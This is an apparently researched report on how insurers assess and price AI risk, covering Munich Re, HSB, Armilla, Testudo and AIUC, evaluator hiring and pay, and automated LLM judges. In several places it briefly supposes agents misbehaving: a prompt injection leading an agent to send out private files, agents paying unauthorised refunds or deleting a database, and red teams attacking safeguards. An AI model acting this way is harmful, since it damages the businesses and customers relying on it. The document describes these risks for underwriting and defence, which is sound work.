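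Such testing may be practical for a fraud model, because the bank's records contain many transactions with known outcomes. But the tests have to match the promise. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about three frauds and reveals almost nothing about whether the model catches them. Supporting a promise to catch 99% of frauds with the same 95% confidence requires about 300 known frauds with no misses. On the podcast Data Science Conversations, Munich Re's Peter Bärnreuther described a 99.9% guarantee for card fraud, which would require about 3,000 known frauds with no misses.

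The rule also gives only the number of failures, not how much each one costs or whether they are spread evenly through the year. They could realistically all happen in one week. Munich Re points out on its *aiSure* product page that AI errors are systematic, so a model keeps making the same mistake until someone notices and corrects it.

### When the customers or the model change

The bound of 0.1% applies to one version of the model and one population of cases. Suppose the bank tested the model properly, but only on domestic card payments, and then starts using it for foreign online purchases, which soon make up 200,000 of its million transactions. If the model gets 2% of these wrong, that is 4,000 failures, four times the supposed maximum for the whole year.

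Prosiegel distinguishes this problem, covariate shift, from concept drift, in which the cases look the same but the right answers change. For example, fraudsters may learn to imitate an ordinary grocery order. Orders that look like this were almost always innocent before, but now some are fraudulent, and a model trained on last year's records will let them through.

The bound also stops applying when the developer updates the model, because the new version may be better overall but fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. The insurer can rerun the same 3,000 cases, which takes little work for a classifier, but they are no longer a fair test if the developer used them to improve the new version. Testing a model that changes every month requires new cases regularly, and the developer can release a new version before an assessor has finished testing the old one.

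Munich Re insures against drift, among other things. Its cover for MKIII, a company whose model helps credit unions decide on loans, includes losses from data drift and from changes in borrowers' behaviour. Leung and colleagues call drift the main risk that aiSure has covered since 2018, although they relied on insurers' public statements, not the policies themselves. The customer is therefore protected when the error estimate goes out of date, and Munich Re bears the risk that it priced the cover on figures that no longer apply. The size of that risk depends on how quickly the customer would notice a change and correct the model. The team has to judge this from the customer's monitoring arrangements, which is closer to an inspector's judgment than to a statistical calculation.

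One of Munich Re's selling points makes the problem slightly worse. Buyers of AI products often run long trials before they commit, and Munich Re asks in its *Frequently Asked Questions* why they should bother when the outcome is insured. But a trial on the buyer's own data is the best way to find out whether the buyer's cases resemble the ones in the vendor's tests. If the buyer skips the trial to save time, the insurer loses an early warning of any mismatch.

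### From fraud models to chatbots and agents

Fraud detection suits this method well. The model has one job and only a few possible answers. Most of its mistakes come to light because customers usually complain about strange payments on their statements. Each mistake has a cost in money, and the bank has years of past cases to test on.

Generative AI has fewer of these advantages, as Munich Re acknowledged in *Insuring Generative AI*, published in February 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024). A contract can be summarised in many acceptable ways, and reviewers may disagree about whether a given summary is acceptable. A false statement can look plausible and go unnoticed for some time. The same model may do very well at one task and badly at another, and Munich Re considers it "nearly impossible" to determine a constant level of performance for a model used across many different tasks.

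Munich Re's solution is to insure something much narrower. The test should cover a single specified task, and the developer should limit the topics and format of users' questions. The two sides must clearly define a false or harmful answer, then test the model on a representative sample of the questions it might be asked. Each answer is then either right or wrong, and Munich Re can treat the chatbot much as it treats a fraud model.

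This could work for a chatbot that only answers questions about a bank's mortgage terms, because a reviewer can check each answer against the terms. It would still be expensive. If a reviewer needs five minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. An agent that can use a company's email, files and software is much harder to fit into the scheme. Nobody can draw a representative sample of the tasks it might receive next year, since its users haven't thought of them yet. Its failures also have no typical cost, because they can range from an awkward email to a deleted database.

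Many generative products also run on a model owned by another company, which may update it without telling the customer. Munich Re proposes adjusting the guaranteed level of performance, adjusting the fee, or pausing the guarantee when it expects or detects a serious decline. Pausing protects the insurer from a risk it can no longer estimate, but the customer could lose its cover just as the product becomes unreliable. Several clients may also depend on similar models, which Bärnreuther lists among the difficulties of the business. Examining a single customer cannot solve this problem. The team has published research on how correlated errors add up.

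For some risks, Munich Re would estimate the frequency of losses by attacking the model. Its white paper suggests simulating many attempts to extract private data and using the success rate to estimate how often breaches will occur. But the number of breaches also depends on how many real attacks there are and whether real attackers think of better methods than the simulated ones.

Munich Re now publicly describes any type of model as insurable, including generative AI, and offers cover for invented answers and copyright infringement. Its researchers are also working on error estimates for language models that would stay valid when the inputs change, which would remove one of the method's main weaknesses. But the white paper, the *Frequently Asked Questions* and the product page contain no claims figures or loss ratios, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the team's estimates have been,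 even for fraud models.

### HSB's own AI cover

HSB brought out an AI policy under its own name in March 2026. It covers small and medium-sized businesses against lawsuits over their use of AI. In one of HSB's examples, an appliance shop employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, which lead to a leak and extensive water damage. Subject to regulators' approval, other insurers, rather than HSB itself, will sell the cover by adding it to their ordinary business policies, some of which now exclude AI.

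Neither the announcement nor the product page mentions any technical testing of the customer's AI. The research HSB mentions is a survey of 1,000 businesses, which found that 74% of them already used AI and that copyright infringement was their main AI-related worry. Such a survey helps an insurer decide what to cover, but it won't show whether a particular shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice.

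The reason is probably cost. A small shop's premium would not pay for an engineer to spend even a day on its chatbot, and the shop couldn't give the engineer much access because it rents the software from a vendor. HSB can limit each payout and spread the risk over many small customers. That works less well if thousands of those shops rent the same chatbot. In that case, HSB might find it worthwhile to test the chatbot once, at the vendor, instead of at each shop.

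## Hiring: who can judge frontier models and what they cost

Munich Re's AI team is strongest in statistics, which suits models that do one measurable job. An insurer that wants to cover AI agents or frontier developers also needs people who can deliberately make a general-purpose model fail and work out why. Few people can do this well, and insurers have to compete for them with the companies whose models they would judge.

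### What the work requires

An insurer that wants to know how often an AI customer-service agent will pay undeserved refunds needs someone to test it. That person has to write realistic refund requests that should be refused, connect the agent to a dummy payment system, run it thousands of times, and read enough transcripts to tell the agent's failures from faults in the test. METR's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes similar work on frontier models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests these models for dangerous capabilities and wants engineers who work fast but read closely enough to spot bugs in transcripts. Large tests also need people to run the computers. For another vacancy, METR (2026) requires at least eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure, because the engineer will keep many thousands of isolated test environments running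 at once.

Security testers, by contrast, look for the one attack that gets past a model's safeguards, which an average error rate would hide. In *Misuse Red Team*, a job notice closing on 30 September 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute seeks researchers to attack frontier models' safeguards and build software that automates the attacks. Good candidates would have published at leading machine-learning conferences.

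None of these people needs to know what a failure costs. An actuary has to turn test results into an expected loss, and a lawyer has to judge which failures would lead to a successful claim. A tester can measure how often a model reproduces copyrighted text, for example, but the insurer pays only if a court holds its customer liable. In *Quantifying AI risks*, Urosevic interviews James Bullock-Webster of the broker New Dawn Risk, who finds it very hard to say how insurers should analyse the copyright suits against model developers while the law is unsettled.

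Few people have all of these skills, and insurers mostly recruit for them separately. Munich Re's job advert *Underwriter Insure AI (m/f/d)* is for someone to find and underwrite AI business, mainly liability risks. Another Munich Re advert is for a research scientist on the same team, who would assess clients' models and estimate how often a generative system makes things up. Armilla, a Toronto company that tests and insures AI models, divides the work similarly. Its advert *Applied Scientist, AI Risk* describes a scientist who tests models and works with underwriters and actuaries to turn the findings into prices.

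At the other extreme, *Head of Underwriting*, by the recruitment firm Galecki Search Associates, advertises a job at an unnamed AI insurance start-up. It asks for ten years of underwriting experience in technology, cyber or professional liability, and lists no machine-learning skills. That is reasonable if the new head will have testers to rely on. Otherwise, the start-up will have someone who can negotiate an AI policy but can't judge how hard a test is.

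### Where the experts work

Frontier developers employ people to do all of this testing, and give them material that outsiders lack. For its role *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI wants someone to study real incidents and turn them into repeatable tests. An insurer that hired this person away would get the skill but not the incident records. The person's knowledge of OpenAI's models would also go out of date as new ones replaced them.

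Much of the work at AI developers has little to do with insurance claims. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* role, engineers build autonomous systems that behave like a hostile AI, then develop other agents to defend against them. That experience would be valuable to an insurer covering a frontier developer against catastrophe. An insurer covering a retailer's chatbot could manage with a competent software engineer who had learned to run evaluations, and such engineers are easier to find. OpenAI doesn't require previous safety experience for its agent-safety post, so more people could learn the work than already do it.

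Developers can't keep all their specialists, and some have already left for a start-up and a government institute rather than an established insurer. The start-up, AIUC, says in *Forward-Deployed Engineer* (2026) that its staff come from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the consultancy McKinsey. The government's AI Security Institute has technical staff who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither employer gives numbers or says what these people did before, which matters because someone who worked in sales at Anthropic, for example, would not help much with red teaming.

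An insurer can also get some help without hiring anyone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as authors alongside employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, although Trout and colleagues note that authorship doesn't imply an employer's endorsement. Insurers can learn from this kind of collaboration which tests are worth running, but they still need people to run them on a particular customer.

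### What the posts pay

The following pay ranges come from job notices. Three of the notices are from Corgi, an American insurance start-up, for a *Founding Actuary*, a *Senior Property & Casualty Underwriter* and an underwriting post in London. Another, xAI's *Software Engineer, Evals* (2026), is from a developer that pays less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Employer | Post | Advertised annual pay |
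|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research engineer, red team | $320,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 plus equity |
| METR | Member of technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 |
| AIUC | Forward-deployed engineer | $200,000–$400,000 |
| xAI | Software engineer, evaluations | $175,000–$275,000 plus equity |
| Corgi | Founding actuary | $150,000–$250,000 plus equity |
| Corgi | Senior underwriter, US | $125,000–$160,000 |
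| AI Security Institute | Misuse red team, UK | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Corgi | Underwriter, London | £50,000–£80,000 |

The lowest salary for Anthropic's post is exactly twice the highest that Corgi offers a senior underwriter in the United States. Corgi is only one start-up, and an established insurer may pay more or less. Advertised ranges are also a poor guide to what a typical employee earns. They usually leave out bonuses and equity, and equity could be worth a great deal at a developer, so the true pay gap between insurers and the leading developers is probably wider than the table shows.

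METR has no equity to offer and competes on salary. In *Careers*, it claims that its base pay is competitive with that of the top AI companies. METR's notice for a research post gives a somewhat lower range, $250,000 to $450,000. In both that notice and the one for technical staff, METR says it is open to paying exceptional researchers much more, so an insurer that matched the top of either range could still be outbid.

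The AI Security Institute recruits staff with a top salary of £145,000 (about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound), well below the bottom of METR's range. It could offer that much only by going outside the usual civil-service pay framework and adding a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. An insurer could make a similar exception for testers, though it might find it hard to justify to its senior underwriters paying a junior colleague more than them.

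London insurers can probably compete with the institute on salary, at least for junior staff, whom it pays £65,000 to £75,000. They will find it harder to match its other benefits. The institute gives researchers access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to publish. A researcher who wants to work on the newest models has good reason to turn down an insurer that can only test what its customers allow, so limited access also makes it harder for insurers to hire.

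### How much premium would pay for a team

As an illustration, an insurer that employed ten specialists at $400,000 each would spend $4 million a year. If it could spend 5% of its AI premium on technical assessment, it would need $80 million of AI premium to pay for them. The $400,000 is close to the middle of METR's salary range and excludes benefits and computing. If the full cost of each specialist were $600,000, the insurer would need $120 million.

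It is hard to say how close any insurer is to $80 million in annual AI premiums. Trout and colleagues recommend that regulators have insurers report the number of AI policies they sell and the premiums they collect, which suggests that nobody has a reliable total. The indirect evidence points to a small market. Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still "silent" coverage, for which they charge nothing extra. Armilla had only 19 employees in total, according to Built In Toronto's *Armilla AI*. If the whole market were worth $200 million a year, an invented figure, and ten insurers shared it equally, each would have $1 million for assessment, enough for two and a half specialists. The market would have to be four times as large, or $800 million a year, for each insurer to afford a team of ten.

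Even an insurer that reached $80 million in premiums might not be able to assess its customers thoroughly. If the average premium were $20,000, it would have 4,000 customers. Ten people working 1,800 hours a year could give each customer four and a half hours. In that time, a specialist could read a test report and ask some good questions, but could not design and run new tests. AIUC describes running thousands of evaluations on a customer's live system, after an engineer has learned how the system works and connected it to AIUC's software.

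A frontier developer, by contrast, could pay a very large premium. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one paid $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. At the same 5%, its insurer would have $0.9 million to $1.5 million for assessment, enough to pay two to four specialists to work on that developer all year. If frontier developers buy cover at these prices, salaries are not the main obstacle to assessing them. But several insurers would normally divide a policy this large, so each would have only a fraction of the money unless they agreed to rely on the same assessment.

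The $80 million threshold applies only if an insurer has to pay for its experts out of AI premium. A large insurer doesn't, because AI can also cause claims on its ordinary policies. If it collects $2 billion a year for professional and general liability, a $4 million team would pay for itself by reducing claims by 0.2% of premium. The team might do this by finding the few customers whose agents have dangerous permissions. But excluding AI from those policies altogether is cheaper, and many insurers are trying to do that. An exclusion requires some legal drafting and may lose the insurer a few customers, but the insurer no longer needs to know whether a customer's agent is safe.

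Start-ups can hire before they earn premiums because investors cover the cost. AIUC had raised $55 million by August 2026, enough to pay the ten hypothetical specialists for more than 13 years if it had no other expenses. Established insurers have far more money, but a manager there usually has to justify a new team by the business it will bring in.

### Sharing experts

If ten insurers each collect $8 million of AI premium, none can afford the team of ten alone, but they can afford it together. They can share the team through one of several kinds of firm that already work for many insurers, so they don't have to set up a joint company.

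One option is for reinsurers to assess the models. Munich Re's underwriting notice mentions "whitelabeled" reinsurance, in which another insurer sells the AI cover under its own name and Munich Re takes on risk from it. The insurer supplies the customers and licences, and can leave the model testing to Munich Re. This keeps the main advantage of Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors, which is that the company that does the assessment also pays when it is wrong.

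A managing general agent (MGA) is a specialist firm that selects and prices risks on behalf of insurers, which supply the capital. An MGA can concentrate on one kind of risk and spread the cost of its experts across several insurers. Its incentive to judge risks well is weaker than a reinsurer's, since it typically earns commission on each policy while the insurers pay the claims. Insurers can tie part of the commission to the profit on the policies, but a rare and severe failure might not happen until years after the MGA has been paid.

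Brokers have a more limited role. Bullock-Webster thinks they can interpret between insurers and technology companies, which he says speak "completely different languages". A broker who understands AI can help a customer describe its system properly and explain that description to the underwriter. But the broker usually works for the customer and wants the sale to go through, so an insurer shouldn't treat the broker's explanation as an independent assessment.

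Insurers that share a team of experts are all exposed to its mistakes, whichever firm employs the team. If ten insurers rely on one team and it overlooks a weakness in a popular model, all ten will have charged too little for the same risk, whereas a mistake by one of ten separate teams would affect only one insurer. This is a serious drawback in a market where a single model can already cause many claims at once, though sharing a team may still be better than having no experts.

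### Who pays for training

An insurer could try to train its existing staff. Urosevic reports that New Dawn Risk invited a developer who had built and sold a large language model to give Lloyd's underwriters a two-hour seminar. Underwriters can learn some useful questions in two hours, such as what data an agent can reach, but not how to check the answers. Munich Re offers its data and AI staff more substantial training, with structured courses and a study programme in data science, and lets them move between AI roles across the company. Students in Armilla AI's *Summer Intern, AI Evaluation* role help build tests for language models. This gives them practical experience but is unlikely to produce more than a few new specialists a year.

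When an insurer invests in serious training, other employers can benefit. Suppose an insurer pays an underwriter $160,000 and spends another $100,000 teaching her to evaluate AI agents. If she becomes good enough to work at METR, she could earn at least $286,000. The insurer must then raise her pay by at least $126,000 a year or lose her. If it has to pay the market rate, it would have done better to let somebody else train her. Every insurer can reason this way, so the industry trains fewer people than it needs.

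Insurers are less likely to have trained staff poached if the training is specific to insurance. METR and OpenAI have little use for someone who can convert an agent's error rate into a price or write a policy condition about prompt injection. Other insurers would want that person, but they pay on a similar scale. An insurer therefore has more reason to teach its underwriters to read red-teaming reports than to do red-teaming, which a shared team could provide.

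Free-riding weakens the incentive to develop tests as well as the incentive to train people. If one insurer spends $2 million finding out which safeguards prevent losses and then requires them in its policies, a competitor can read the policy wording, require the same safeguards for almost nothing, and charge less. Trout and colleagues consider parts of this work a public good and want insurers to fund a joint research body, as American car insurers do with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs crash tests. Joint funding would deal with free-riding among the members, but developers could still hire the body's best researchers.

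### Automated testing

The need for scarce staff would fall if software could do most of the testing. AIUC is working towards a product that runs evaluations from start to finish without an engineer. An important part of it is the "LLM judge", a language model that decides whether each of another model's answers is a failure. The duties in AIUC's job posting *Artificial Intelligence Research Engineer* include improving these judges.

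A judge could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 10,000 test conversations. At five minutes each, a person would need 833 hours to read all 10,000. If a judge catches 80 of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 good conversations, which is 99, a person can read the 179 flagged conversations in about 15 hours.

An insurer that skipped those 15 hours would put the failure rate at 1.8% instead of 1%, because more than half of the flagged conversations were fine. The 20 missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among the 9,821 conversations that the judge approved. A reviewer who read 500 of these at random would take about 42 hours and expect to find one. A quicker check is to plant 100 known failures among the conversations and count how many the judge catches. But someone has to write failures as subtle as real ones, or the judge will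 look better than it is.

The checker therefore needs to understand both the agent and the judge. The agent and the judge may also make the same mistakes, because the judge is a language model too and may come from the same developer as the agent's model. If both models have learned the same false claim about refunds, the judge will approve it whenever the agent makes it. A second judge from another developer would catch some of these errors, but a person would still have to decide which judge was right when they disagreed.

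AIUC's hiring suggests which tasks are hardest to automate. It is recruiting the forward-deployed engineer partly because each customer's agents have a different interface and a different definition of failure. The engineer also makes the final decision on whether a customer meets AIUC's standard. METR already runs its evaluations with specialised software, but admits that it can't run them with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require. Better models will probably take over more of the set-up work, and could do so quickly. The person who signs off the results is harder to replace, because an insurer that uses software to judge a customer's model still needs the expertise to tell when that software is wrong.

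Automation could still lower these costs considerably. If two specialists with good software could do the work of ten, the insurer would spend $800,000 on salaries and perhaps $1 million on software and computing. If that spending were 5% of its AI premium, it would need $36 million of premium instead of $80 million. More than half of the spending would go to tools that work as well for one insurer's customers as for another's, so insurers would have at least as much reason to share the tools as to share experts.

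## Armilla: a model-testing company that became an underwriter

An insurer that can't afford its own testing team can let a managing general agent (MGA) choose its AI customers and set their premiums. Armilla is an MGA that started out selling tests of AI models. According to Armilla AI's *About Armilla*, the company began in Toronto in 2020 and has completed more than 500 evaluations of AI systems for accuracy, robustness and fairness.

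A test report alone gives the buyer of an AI product limited assurance, because a tester that makes a mistake loses some reputation but no money. Armilla therefore added a warranty, which works much like Munich Re's performance guarantees. Accend, which uses a language model to assess risks, needed an independent audit to bid for work from a large financial technology firm. Its co-founder says in Armilla AI's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* that Armilla, unlike other auditors, could also offer a warranty.

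Armilla joined Lloyd's programme for start-ups in 2023. A year later it became a coverholder, which allows it to accept risks on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. In April 2025 it launched a liability policy that covers customers against third-party claims over AI failures. Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management's *Case Study* (2025), a business-school teaching case, presented testing as Armilla's proven product and asked whether the company should stick with it, invest in insurance or attempt both. Armilla now calls itself an AI liability insurance specialist.

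### Who judges and who pays

Armilla decides whom to insure and at what price, and other companies pay the claims. Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's, leads the group that backs the liability policy. The group also includes Axis Capital and Convex. Chaucer, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re back the warranty. These insurers can use Armilla's testing team without hiring their own, and Armilla can sell much larger policies than a start-up could fund.

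Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation. Cover is also limited to $5 million per model, so a company with a single AI model can get only a fifth of that. The per-model limit protects the insurers if Armilla misjudges one customer's system, but it protects them less against a fault that many customers share. If 100 customers had products built on the same underlying model and each made the maximum claim for one product, the insurers would owe $500 million.

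The policy as launched paid only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla AI reposted. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. But a chatbot that stayed at 95% would still get 5,000 of every 100,000 answers wrong, and if one of those led to an expensive lawsuit, the policy might pay nothing. Armilla's estimate of normal performance therefore affects which claims succeed as well as the policy's price.

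Armilla describes the January 2026 version as an "all risks" policy, and it is broader than before, but some of the cover described in Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* still depends on an AI system "underperforming". In one example, an AI purchasing agent places orders with the wrong suppliers, and the policy applies once the agent's accuracy falls below a figure set in the contract.

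### The arrangement with Chaucer's cyber policies

In February 2026 Chaucer launched Vanguard AI with Armilla rather than extend its own cyber policies to cover AI. Vanguard AI combines two policies. Chaucer's provides $10 million for cyber attacks, outages and faulty technology services (Mixides, *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI*, 2026). Armilla's provides $25 million or more for losses from a model's behaviour when there has been no cyber event. Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, said he didn't want AI claims to fall on policies that weren't priced for them (Chaucer and Armilla AI, *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, 2026).

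Some losses could fall under either policy. If a prompt injection causes a customer's AI agent to send out private files, both an attack and a model failure have contributed. Vanguard AI has rules for dividing such claims by the source of the harm, but someone still has to determine the source. Chaucer has a financial interest in the answer because it shares the losses on Armilla's policy with other insurers, while the cyber policy is its own.

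### What goes into an assessment

Suppose a retailer wants insurance for a chatbot that handles refunds. Armilla's public descriptions identify the factors that go into an assessment but don't give a formula for combining them.

The retailer supplies much of the evidence. Armilla AI's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* lists monitoring records, evaluations, audits, proof of conformity with a standard, and evidence of how well the company governs its AI. Some of this may come through Armilla's partners. The first, Trustible, sells software for managing AI governance and compliance. Under the partnership, announced in Armilla AI's *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* (2025), a retailer that already uses this software should find it easier to get cover.

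Armilla adds information from its own databases of AI incidents, lawsuits and regulations. These might show, for example, whether customers have sued other retailers over refunds that a chatbot invented.

The assessment also requires a technical evaluation of the chatbot. Armilla may run it, or the customer can provide one, according to panel answers in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026). Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, considers robustness the most important part of the company's own testing. He explains in The Insurer's *Armilla AI CEO* that the company gives a model data unlike its training data and observes how it performs. For the refund chatbot, that might mean a complaint that mixes up two orders or a question about a product the shop no longer sells.

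Armilla then estimates how likely the chatbot's performance is to decline and what that would cost. It can offer a policy, refuse, or send the retailer to a partner for help and reconsider later. It has refused applicants whose governance was immature and whose use of AI it couldn't confidently assess.

The weakest part of this process is the evidence that comes from outside Armilla. Governance records can show that the retailer has a procedure for testing its chatbot without showing that the chatbot works. Philip Dawson, Armilla's head of distribution, makes much the same point in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026). Partners also have a reason to make their clients look good, because Armilla encourages them to sell their tools as a route to lower premiums. When a customer supplies an evaluation, Armilla has to judge whether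 it was thorough or easy to pass.

In *AI Insurance* (2026), Armilla AI offers start-ups cover within 24 hours. In that time, it could read existing reports and perhaps run some automated tests, but it could hardly get to know a complicated agent and design new tests for it. Unless the 24 hours start only after the assessment is complete, Armilla must be pricing some policies mainly on other people's evidence.

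Ramakrishnan told Reuters (2025) that Armilla's past tests show how likely AI is to fail in different uses and what losses would follow. The claim about likelihood is easier to believe. If the 500 evaluations covered ten kinds of use equally, Armilla would have 50 examples of each, which is enough to learn how such systems usually go wrong. But an evaluation doesn't show how many errors lead to lawsuits or what the lawsuits cost. In an announcement by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re (2026), Armilla's chief technology officer, Baiju Devani, says more cautiously that the tools for modelling and pricing AI risks still need to develop.

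### The credit-union lending model

The most detailed public example is MKIII's lending model, which predicts which borrowers will default. It uses more than 4,000 facts about each borrower and draws on over 5 million past loans. Armilla AI (2025) announced in November that it had evaluated the model's performance, fairness and robustness and issued a warranty, which pays for verified losses if accuracy falls below agreed thresholds.

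The test scores and thresholds are not public, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the warranty is. Even high accuracy could mean little. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 95% accurate but useless to a lender. An underwriter would need to know how many defaults the model caught and how many good borrowers it rejected.

Past loans are also an incomplete test of this product. Armilla says the model can help people get credit when they might otherwise be refused, but a lender has no repayment record for loans it never made. The model could do well on the borrowers lenders used to accept and badly on the new ones. Armilla's tests with unfamiliar data might reveal erratic predictions, but only the new borrowers' repayments will show whether the predictions are right.

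It is also unclear how much of the risk Armilla's backers carry. Munich Re's August 2025 *Case Study* describes the company's own guarantee on the same model. A February announcement by Instnt and MarkIII (2026) credits the guarantee to Munich Re and doesn't mention Armilla. The two covers might apply to different losses, or one might have replaced the other. MeridianLink's *Mark III* reports that MKIII has insured more than 6,000 loans, but doesn't name the insurer or give the number of defaults.

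### Checking the agent's judgment

When the liability policy launched, Chaucer's Tom Graham said his company would be selective and avoid AI systems it judged too prone to breakdown. But if Chaucer relies on Armilla to identify those systems, it can avoid only the ones Armilla finds.

An MGA's pay can also encourage it to accept too many customers. Suppose an MGA earns a hypothetical 20% commission and is unsure about an applicant who would pay a $50,000 premium. It earns $10,000 if it accepts and nothing if it refuses. If the customer later has a $2 million claim, the insurers pay all of it. But insurers can stop backing the MGA, which would cost it $2 million a year in commission if it sells $10 million of policies annually. This risk should discourage mistakes that show up quickly, but it is a weaker deterrent against a rare failure that may never happen.

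Making the underwriting agent pay part of each loss would help. In describing its business, Armilla names the insurers behind its policies but doesn't mention paying any share of losses itself, though its private contracts could require it to. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that monitors AI agents, intends to put its own money behind the risk that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). But a small company can absorb only small losses, so the insurers would still have to cover the largest ones.

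Chaucer and Greenlight Re are also investors in Armilla, which entitles them to part of any profit and may give them a closer view of how the company works. Their investment doesn't make Armilla pay for bad decisions, and it could make Chaucer slower to drop Armilla as an agent.

Poor judgment will show up in claims only slowly. Suppose an agent insures 50 companies and predicts that 2% of them, or one company, will make a claim each year, when the true rate is 4%, or two companies. There is about a 40% chance that the first year will bring one claim or none, which would make the agent look competent. With 500 companies, the chance of seeing no more than the predicted ten claims would be only about 1%. Both figures assume that claims are independent, which might not be true if the companies share a model.

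Armilla's public material gives examples of possible claims, but not the number of claims paid or the loss ratio. The liability policy has existed only since April 2025, and lawsuits often take years, so even the full claims record would probably be too short to support many conclusions.

An insurer without technical staff could evaluate the agent's testing sooner by asking the agent to record a prediction of each system's performance, such as 95% accuracy after six months, and then comparing it with the customer's monitoring data. Every policy would then provide evidence, including those with no claims. The insurer could also pay an outside laboratory to repeat a random sample of the agent's tests. It would need some outside help to confirm that the measurements were comparable, but much less than to assess every customer itself.

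### Testudo and the evidence from lawsuits

Testudo, another start-up from the Lloyd's programme, instead scans data on American lawsuits to see where liability for generative AI is coming from. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that Testudo can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" about the customer's business, how it uses AI and which company provides the underlying model.

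Armilla also keeps a litigation database. A liability insurer needs both test results and court records. A test might show that a chatbot gives wrong advice in 2% of conversations, but court records are better evidence of which kinds of wrong advice lead people to sue and how much they recover.

Under Testudo's method, two companies with the same model provider and similar businesses may get similar quotes even if one has much better safeguards. On the panel that Buckley summarised, Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, argued that underwriting from broad litigation trends is unlikely to encourage safer systems. Dawson adds that most existing lawsuits concern older and less autonomous AI. He has a commercial reason to favour testing, but he is probably right about agents, which have had little time to generate lawsuits.

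Speed could also affect which customers each company attracts. A business that knows its chatbot is unreliable has good reason to prefer a one-hour quote to a technical evaluation. Testudo would then insure some customers that Armilla would have refused. Testudo does try to reduce its customers' risks after selling a policy, which may partly offset this disadvantage.

### Deployers, vendors and frontier developers

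Armilla sells to deployers and to companies that build AI products, but most of the customers it names are builders: MKIII, Accend, Private AI and SkyHive. The clearest example of a deployer is the telecommunications company TELUS, which had Armilla evaluate a customer-support tool. TELUS's published comment is about the evaluation and doesn't mention insurance.

Armilla avoids insuring AI for medical diagnostics and mental-health applications, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* still lists healthcare as a covered sector, so a hospital might be able to insure a scheduling assistant but not a program that reads scans.

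Armilla names no frontier developer among its insured customers, and its $25 million in coverage would be very small for one. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, and Armilla's policy would have covered less than 2% of that.

Armilla works alongside OpenAI and Google in the Appia Foundation, which it joined in June 2026 as a founding member and the first from the insurance industry. Appia is writing shared specifications for what an assessment of an AI system should check and how. If assessors adopt them, an insurer could more easily compare Armilla's findings with another firm's. But membership doesn't make OpenAI or Google a customer of Armilla, and Dawson's description of the foundation doesn't mention insurers getting access to the two companies' models.

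## AIUC: a technical standard joined to audits and insurance

Armilla sold tests first and insurance later. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers both and has written a standard, AIUC-1, that sets out which safeguards an AI agent should have and how to test them. A company whose agent passes the tests and an outside audit gets a certificate. Insurers can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and on what terms, so they need fewer experts on staff.

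AIUC's founders have worked at organisations with the expertise that insurers lack. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was a product lead at Anthropic. Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, sits on its board and is a former insurance partner at McKinsey, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. The third founder, Brandon Wang, is chief technology officer. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. In *AIUC $40m*, Neely (2026) reports a further $40 million, citing an interview with Kvist, which would account for the $55 million AIUC had raised by August 2026.

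Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of AIUC's first investors. That could be awkward if AIUC ever had to decide whether Anthropic's model or a customer's configuration had caused a loss.

### What the standard requires

The version of AIUC-1 released on 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some call for a safeguard, such as limiting the data an agent can reach, and others for a document, such as a plan for who will act if the agent gives a customer harmful advice. Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers attack the agent, try to make it give harmful or irrelevant answers, check how often it invents facts, and see whether it misuses its tools. They also test for risks specific to the customer.

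AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company responsible for the agent would show how it restricts the agent's payment tools, limits transactions, and records the agent's actions. Requiring a person to approve sensitive payments would be optional. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions and open restricted data.

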